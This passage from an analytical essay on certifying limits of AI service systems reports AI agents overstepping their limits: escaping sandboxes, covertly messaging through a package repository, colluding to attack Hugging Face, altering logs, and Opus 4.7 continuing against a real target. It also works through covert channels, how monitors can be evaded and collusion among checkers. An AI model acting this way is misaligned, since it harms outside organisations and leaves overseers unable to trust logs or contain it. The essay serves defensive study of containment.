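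| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The graph includes every connection | An analyser's graph of the code, a person's reading of every call it couldn't resolve, and logs of past runs |
| Only the queue's own code can change the counters | File permissions, a reading of the code, and attempts to file jobs with a false depth |
| The queue returns a run only if it never started | Tests that crash the runner and drop its replies |
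| No program can leave the runner or continue past two hours | Network rules, and attempts by capable models to escape |
| The deployer accepts only the approved file, once per approval | A reading of the code, and attempts to swap files and reuse approvals |
| Only people can file requests or approve models | Logins that require a physical key |
| Only the scores pass from one request to later ones | Comparisons of every disk before and after test requests |

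The evidence for the counters is fairly strong, because the queue is a short, ordinary program that a person can read. The evidence for the runner is weaker, since failed attempts to escape don't prove that escape is impossible. Nearly every limit in the certificate depends on the runner, because a program that escaped it might change the counters, leave text in another store or reach the deployer.

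OpenAI tests its training systems in a similar way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access while teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Monitoring the research service's outgoing traffic could reveal that an assumption in the proof had failed, although it would not make the proof stronger.

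The last part of the certificate lists the changes that void it:

- a new tool, store or connection, or broader permissions for an existing part;
- new code in the queue, runner, score store, gate or deployer;
- a second copy of the queue;
- a timer or program that files requests in place of an employee;
- use of a model that the service trained as its own planner, coder or reviewer;
- use of the website's logs as training data;
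- a recorded connection that is missing from the graph.

If the company changes only a number, the analyst can redo the arithmetic. A depth of three, for example, would allow 40 jobs, 800 runs and 1,600 GPU-hours. Replacing the coder with a different language model changes neither the graph nor the arithmetic, because the analysis assumes that an agent may use any connection it has. But a more capable coder might escape from a runner that contained the old one, so the company has to repeat the escape tests before relying on the certificate again.

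### Comparison with a safety case

Engineers in safety-critical industries write a related document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The example's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and supports them with evidence. It also lists "warrants", the conditions that a step in the argument depends on, and "defeaters", which could undo a claim. The certificate's assumptions are like warrants, and the changes that void it are like defeaters.

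But the certificate gives no probability of harm, and the service could cause harm while staying within every limit. For example, the release manager might approve a classifier that regularly mistakes leaking batteries for torn cardboard. The certificate could support a narrower claim in a safety case, such as that generated programs can't act outside the service. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category for such claims, which hold only under stated constraints.

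The two documents may also need different boundaries. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that a safety argument starts by separating the system from its environment, and that a boundary drawn too tightly leaves out risks the designer is responsible for. The certificate's boundary excludes the website, which is acceptable for counting runs, but a safety case with that boundary would leave out the misclassified batteries. Long also notes that safety arguments usually concentrate on intended use, whereas the certificate's limits also apply when a request contains malicious instructions.

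OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases as a process.

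OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring during training, but not deployment, according to The Indian Express. A certificate like the research service's would contribute mostly to containment. The guidelines also recommend keeping records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. These would be useful evidence for the certificate's first assumption, because an agent could not erase the trace of having used a connection missing from the graph.

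Much of the proposal has no counterpart in the certificate because it concerns the people in charge. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the proposal's provisions for recording dissent, getting approval from senior leaders, rolling back a run and investigating incidents. thezvi thinks the list is good but doubts that following all of it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The research service could adopt some of these practices at its gate, where the certificate shows only that a person approved each model, not that the person had good reason to.

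## Hidden connections, outside services and opaque models

The research service's certificate holds only if the graph includes every connection, so an analyst can search the graph correctly and still be wrong about the running system. Extractors miss some connections whose targets a program chooses at run time. Others are missing because nobody thought of them as connections, because they run through another company's service, or because they lie inside a single node.

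### Channels that nobody designed

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described what he called the confinement problem. A customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its author. The program might save the data to a file or send it in a message, and a graph of permissions would show both routes. But it might also encode the data in the amount it bills the customer, since the author gets a copy of the bill. Or it might repeatedly open and close a shared file, so that another program could read a one or a zero from whether the file was busy. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a route not meant to carry information at all, such as one program's effect on the speed of another.

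The research service could easily have a hidden connection. Its score store holds one byte per run, and the company deliberately left out times. But if the store is a folder with a separate file for each score, most operating systems will record when each file last changed, and a later planner might be able to read those times. A training program can finish at any moment within its two hours, so its finishing time, to the nearest second, has 7,200 possible values and can carry about 12.8 bits, more than the eight bits in the score. Over 260 runs, the times could carry about 416 bytes on top of the 260 that the certificate allows.

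The company could close most of this channel by writing the lasting scores to a single file when the request ends. The one remaining timestamp could carry about three bytes over a 30-day request.

To account for covert channels, an analyst can draw every shared resource (a disk, a processor, a software cache) as a node, with arrows to and from each component that uses it. Lampson's simplest rule was stricter. It forbade a confined program to call any other program, and he considered it impractical. To certify a useful system, an analyst will usually have to estimate how much information a covert channel can carry, because ruling out such channels would mean sharing nothing.

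### A package repository that became a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation in which tens of thousands of agents were each meant to work alone, without internet access. METR, which evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

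The messages passed through a package repository that the agents used to install software. The repository didn't keep users' activity separate. If a diagram shows the repository only as a source of software, with one arrow to each agent, no agent can reach another. If each agent also has an arrow back to the repository, any agent can reach any other. For 1,200 agents, those 1,200 extra arrows create paths between 1,438,800 sender-receiver pairs.

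OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, during a training run. One internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the repository in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance. Their staff rebuilt the repository, which happened to clear the board, but the agents had made another board by 8 July. Emptying a store leaves the write route in place, as it would if the price watcher's owner only deleted its notes once.

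The board undermined the limits on individual agents. According to OpenAI, it let agents preserve notes, continue one another's work and pool the computing power of separate evaluations. METR describes one agent giving a new agent a dossier of its unfinished research, so a project could continue after the run that started it had ended.

A component may not use a connection until it has a reason to look for it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many were probably impossible. An analyst who leaves out a connection because agents have never used it is relying on a record that partly reflects easier tasks.

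Logs are also weaker evidence when agents can alter them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained records that the agents had altered. All the alterations METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The unalterable records that OpenAI's guidelines recommend would avoid this problem.

Even well-informed people misunderstood the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls initially assuming that a few agents had broken out of their sandboxes separately.

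### An internet connection that two companies missed

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the evaluation environments. Neither company knew about the access until the review.

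Here the declared graph misled the models as well as the people. For most of each run, the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had described the connection. The evidence is mixed. In all four runs of one evaluation, the older Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

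A random sample of 1,000 old runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six, so reading one would have been a poor way to find the problem. Trying to open each connection that the graph leaves out is much quicker. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

The same test might not have prevented the escape at OpenAI. Its staff had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Unlike Anthropic's models, which used a connection that was already open, OpenAI's agents created a new one. The graph of a system with very capable components can therefore depend on what those components can do, which limits how fully an analyst can determine it in advance.

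### Does the attack count against Drexler on collusion?

Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems, even superintelligent ones, is fragile and easy to disrupt under certain conditions, including that the systems are diverse. An attack by 700 agents met almost none of these conditions, so it is weaker evidence against him than it looks.

METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype. The rest were copies of OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents shared the aim of fooling the same automated scorer, and they dealt with one another repeatedly over several days on a board that any of them could read. Drexler expects conditions like these to make collusion easier.

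Sol's presence is weak evidence that different models can collude, because two models from one developer may well have learned similar habits. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents worked together on shared tasks. Sol made up about a tenth of the 1,196 transcripts from METR's main search but only about a twentieth of the attackers. It may have joined less readily, although these figures are rough and don't account for when each agent was running.

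Some agents refused to join the attack and it still went on, which is a more serious difficulty for Drexler. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. A price-fixing ring may collapse when one member undercuts the others, but a break-in needs only enough willing participants. One refusal matters much more when the refusing agent's job is to check the others and it can report to a person. Drexler mainly uses the argument for this kind of checking, where some AI systems criticise and monitor the rest.

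Diversity makes a large difference to such checks. If ten checkers each have a 90 per cent chance of going along with a plot, the chance that all ten do so is about 35 per cent when they decide independently, but 90 per cent when they are copies that always decide alike. METR met a version of this problem when it used Sol agents to analyse the transcripts. It found that the Sol agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that they had misled the investigators.

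The attack therefore doesn't refute Drexler's claim about diverse systems, because hardly any of the systems were diverse. It does count against the idea that his conditions will arise naturally. Running many copies of one strong model on shared infrastructure is cheap and convenient. OpenAI also thought it had set up separate agents on separate problems, much as Drexler recommends. That separation depended on there being no connections between the agents, and one overlooked connection was enough to break it.

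### Two services with different owners

Suppose a manufacturer's ordering assistant answers requests by asking a supplier's quoting assistant for a quote. The quoting assistant asks the customer's system about anything unclear, then returns a price. Each company's graph shows the other company as an endpoint, so neither graph has a loop. But if the ordering assistant treats a question from the supplier as a new request, which may need a new quote, the two assistants can call each other forever.

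Limiting each assistant to ten outgoing calls per request doesn't help, because every call starts a new request at the other company. One order could lead to ten calls in the first round, 100 in the second and a million in the sixth. Each company would see only its own share of the cost, whereas in the case of the $47,000 bill, one company owned both agents and could see all of it. The two companies might also be unwilling to show each other their graphs.

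The internet has a similar problem, since no operator has a complete map of it. Every packet of data carries a number, at most 255, and each router subtracts one before passing the packet on. When the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet, so a packet caught in a loop disappears even if nobody knows the loop exists.

The two companies could attach a number like this to each request. Only one of them needs to lower it, as long as the other returns it without raising it. If the supplier removes the number, the manufacturer can refuse the request or count it against a fixed daily allowance. The allowance limits how much the loop can run each day but doesn't end it.

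An analyst who knows nothing about an outside service should assume that it can call any entry point open to it. This adds a possible loop to almost every service that both makes and accepts outside calls. The analyst needs some assurance from the outside service's owner to remove those loops from the graph.

### When two secure services leak together

Connecting services can break some security properties that each service has alone. One is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Roughly, it means that nothing confidential users do affects what outsiders can see. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two services can each satisfy a version of this property and lose it when they are connected.

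In rough outline, his example is a service that receives confidential messages from customers and sends a random number of confidential dummy messages. At an agreed signal, it stops counting and publishes whether the number of confidential messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Because the number of dummies is random, either answer is possible whatever the customers did, so an outsider learns nothing from it.

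When two of these services are connected so that each sends its dummies to the other, every dummy adds one to both counts. If no customer has written to either service, the counts are equal and the two words match. If a customer has sent one message to one of the services, the words differ. The dummies no longer hide the customer's activity, because their effects cancel out when the two words are compared.

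McCullough also defined a stricter property, called restrictiveness, which a connected pair of services has whenever both services have it. Searching a dataflow graph is stricter still. The published word depends on the number of confidential messages, so an analyst would draw a path from the customer to the public and reject each service before anyone connected them. This is a useful warning if strangers may connect the service to something else, but a false alarm if it will always run alone.

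### Promises at the interface

Companies can certify a joint system without exchanging their full graphs if each makes suitable promises about its own part. The four questions about boundedness suggest what those promises should cover.

| Question | What the other owner would have to promise | What the caller can enforce alone |
|---|---|---|
| Can it run without end? | Every call it makes carries a smaller allowance than the call it received | A deadline, and a cap on calls coming back |
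| Can it act on the world ungated? | A full list of its outside effects and of the services it uses | Withholding logins and permissions |
| Can an aim outlast its task? | What it keeps after each request, and for how long | Sending only what the request needs |
| Can it enlarge itself? | A maximum cost per request, and notice before it gains new tools | A spending cap on the caller's own account |

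The promises must not depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the manufacturer promises to answer if the supplier answers, and the supplier promises to answer if the manufacturer does. Both promises hold even if neither ever answers. A promise that every call carries a smaller allowance avoids this problem, because the allowance eventually runs out whatever the other side does.

The supplier may also use services of its own, so its promise has to cover them too. Lampson proposed the same rule for programs, under which anything a confined program calls must itself be trusted or confined.

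A promise from another owner goes into the certificate as an assumption, and it needs evidence like any other assumption. Anthropic told its models that the evaluation environment had no internet access, but Irregular controlled the machines. Either company could have tested whether the environment had access, and neither did. Anthropic now plans more rigorous checks on its vendors. The options in the right-hand column of the table are safer where they are enough, because the caller doesn't have to trust anyone. However, no caller can stop a supplier from keeping a copy of what it has been sent.

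### A whole system inside one node

A language model writes one token at a time and takes its earlier text as input for the next. This is a loop with a memory, but the graph shows neither. A 100,000-token response repeats the loop 100,000 times. If the model can also run code, it can write a program with a job list, a scheduler and a file of notes, which is equivalent to having the planner and queue inside a single node. An extractor can't find that program's connections before the model writes it.

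This makes no difference to limits that apply at the edge of the node. The research service's runner stops every program after two hours, whatever it contains. The tests for lasting aims are more vulnerable because they look for stores that connect one run with the next. A model that runs for a month could form an aim on the first day and pursue it until the run ends without writing to any store in the graph. The analyst should therefore limit the length of a single run and also check what persists after it. This is already a practical concern, since many of METR's transcripts were millions of tokens long.

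The best-known objection to the services model concerns what happens inside such a node. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised it in a July 2022 review of several alignment proposals. He addressed it to an "Imaginary Eric" and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the real people's views. He expects that a developer who splits AI into services will either get services too weak to matter or put "enough AGI in one of your siloes that you have a whole alignment problem". He sees the plan as an attempt to avoid the central problem instead of solving it. He also expects undivided systems to become dangerous before people and their narrower services can prevent it.

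Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) had made a similar argument in more detail. It argued that stronger services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something competitive. Ngo also doubts that every task can be divided. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work.

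Ngo is most concerned about the service that combines the others. To handle arbitrary tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to run for a very long time, and if it had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would divide this overseer into bounded services too, in which case they would still disagree about how well the divided version could compete. Such an overseer is easy to spot in a capability graph because it has arrows to nearly every other node. Dividing it helps only if the pieces don't form an unbounded loop among themselves.

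### Control at the boundary

Drexler's 2019 report already contained the basis of a reply. The controls it proposes work at a component's boundaries, so they don't require understanding the neural network inside or limiting its intelligence. Drexler adds that giving a component access to outside abilities can limit the abilities it develops internally, presumably because developing an ability improves its training performance less when it can already call that ability from outside.

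This answers part of the objection. A developer can limit the research service's coder to 260 runs without knowing its goals, provided that the runner enforces the limit. But whether the runner can do so depends on the coder's ability. The July attack shows that a boundary can fail when the agents behind it are good enough at finding flaws, so Drexler's control and Soares's hard problem aren't fully separate. A developer who can't align the component needs a stronger boundary as the component becomes more capable.

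Information that is allowed to cross the boundary is also hard to control. A release manager who picks one of 1,000 designs supplies about ten bits of information, while a single page of text takes up about 20,000. The model that wrote the designs therefore determines nearly everything in the chosen design, including any flaw the manager can't see. Soares's dilemma is a serious problem here, because tightening the boundary until only simple answers can pass would reduce this risk but also remove much of the reason for using a powerful model.

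The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, gives another reply in defence of his own proposal, also called an open agency architecture. He agrees that one part of the system would contain a very capable AI. People would direct it with formal specifications, and software would check its output against them before anyone used it. He concedes that this sidesteps the central problem if that problem is building a system humanity could happily defer to for ever. He presents the proposal as a compromise, given how little time and theoretical progress there may be.

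Formal checking would be much better than a tired manager's approval, because an ordinary program can verify a proof even if the system that wrote it is untrustworthy. It suits questions such as whether a training program can open a network connection. Proving that a classifier is safe around leaking batteries would be much harder, since someone would first have to describe batteries, parcels and warehouse staff mathematically. Dalrymple's proposal needs a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, which he expects people would struggle to build unaided. An error in that model could let a harmful plan pass every check.

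The objection matters less for certifying boundedness than for alignment as a whole, because a certificate only has to establish limits that hold even if a component's aims are bad. Limits on time and spending are much easier to establish than limits on the effects of an approved design.

### When nearly everything connects

Including every possible connection is safe, but someone has to review the results. IAL-Scan's candidates were few enough per project for a person to read, but analysing a flexible assistant could produce far more. Suppose the assistant has 20 components that share a notes store, and ten of its actions are consequential. Every component can reach every action through the store, which gives 200 warnings. At 15 minutes each, they would take 50 hours to review, and a team that releases a new version every week would soon stop reading them. The warnings also wouldn't show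 what to fix first, because all the paths really exist.

Useful systems tend to develop this kind of graph because each connection has a purpose. OpenAI's agents could reach the package repository because they needed to install software. Anthropic notes that internet access makes evaluations more realistic, and asks how to weigh that against the risks. Removing connections later is expensive. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" from its response to the attack. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

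Recording how much information each arrow can carry makes a crowded graph more informative than one that shows only which paths exist. The information that passes from one component to another can't exceed the total capacity of any set of arrows whose removal would separate them. If every route from the notes store to the mailer runs through a form with room for 100 bytes, then at most 100 bytes per form can get through, however the rest of the system is connected, though that is enough for a password.

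Another approach is to build a smaller graph for each job. An assistant may need email, a browser and a payment tool over a week, but only the browser for today's request. If software connects only the components a job needs and checks that graph before the job starts, most jobs will have few paths to review. This reduction depends on the jobs sharing nothing, because a common notes store or package repository would join the small graphs back into one large one.

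Developers can also make agents less likely to use a dangerous connection. After the attack, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could make its model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation. But a certificate covers the worst case, and the risk grows with the number of agents. Suppose one agent in 100 would open a forbidden channel, and this change reduces that to one in 10,000. If 20,000 agents run independently, the chance that at least one opens the channel is still about 86 per cent, and the others may then be able to use it.

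Monitoring may catch connections that the graph leaves out. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the monitor were dependable, a certificate could include that 30-minute limit. But OpenAI's claim is based on an incident it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how soon the monitor would notice a new kind of connection.
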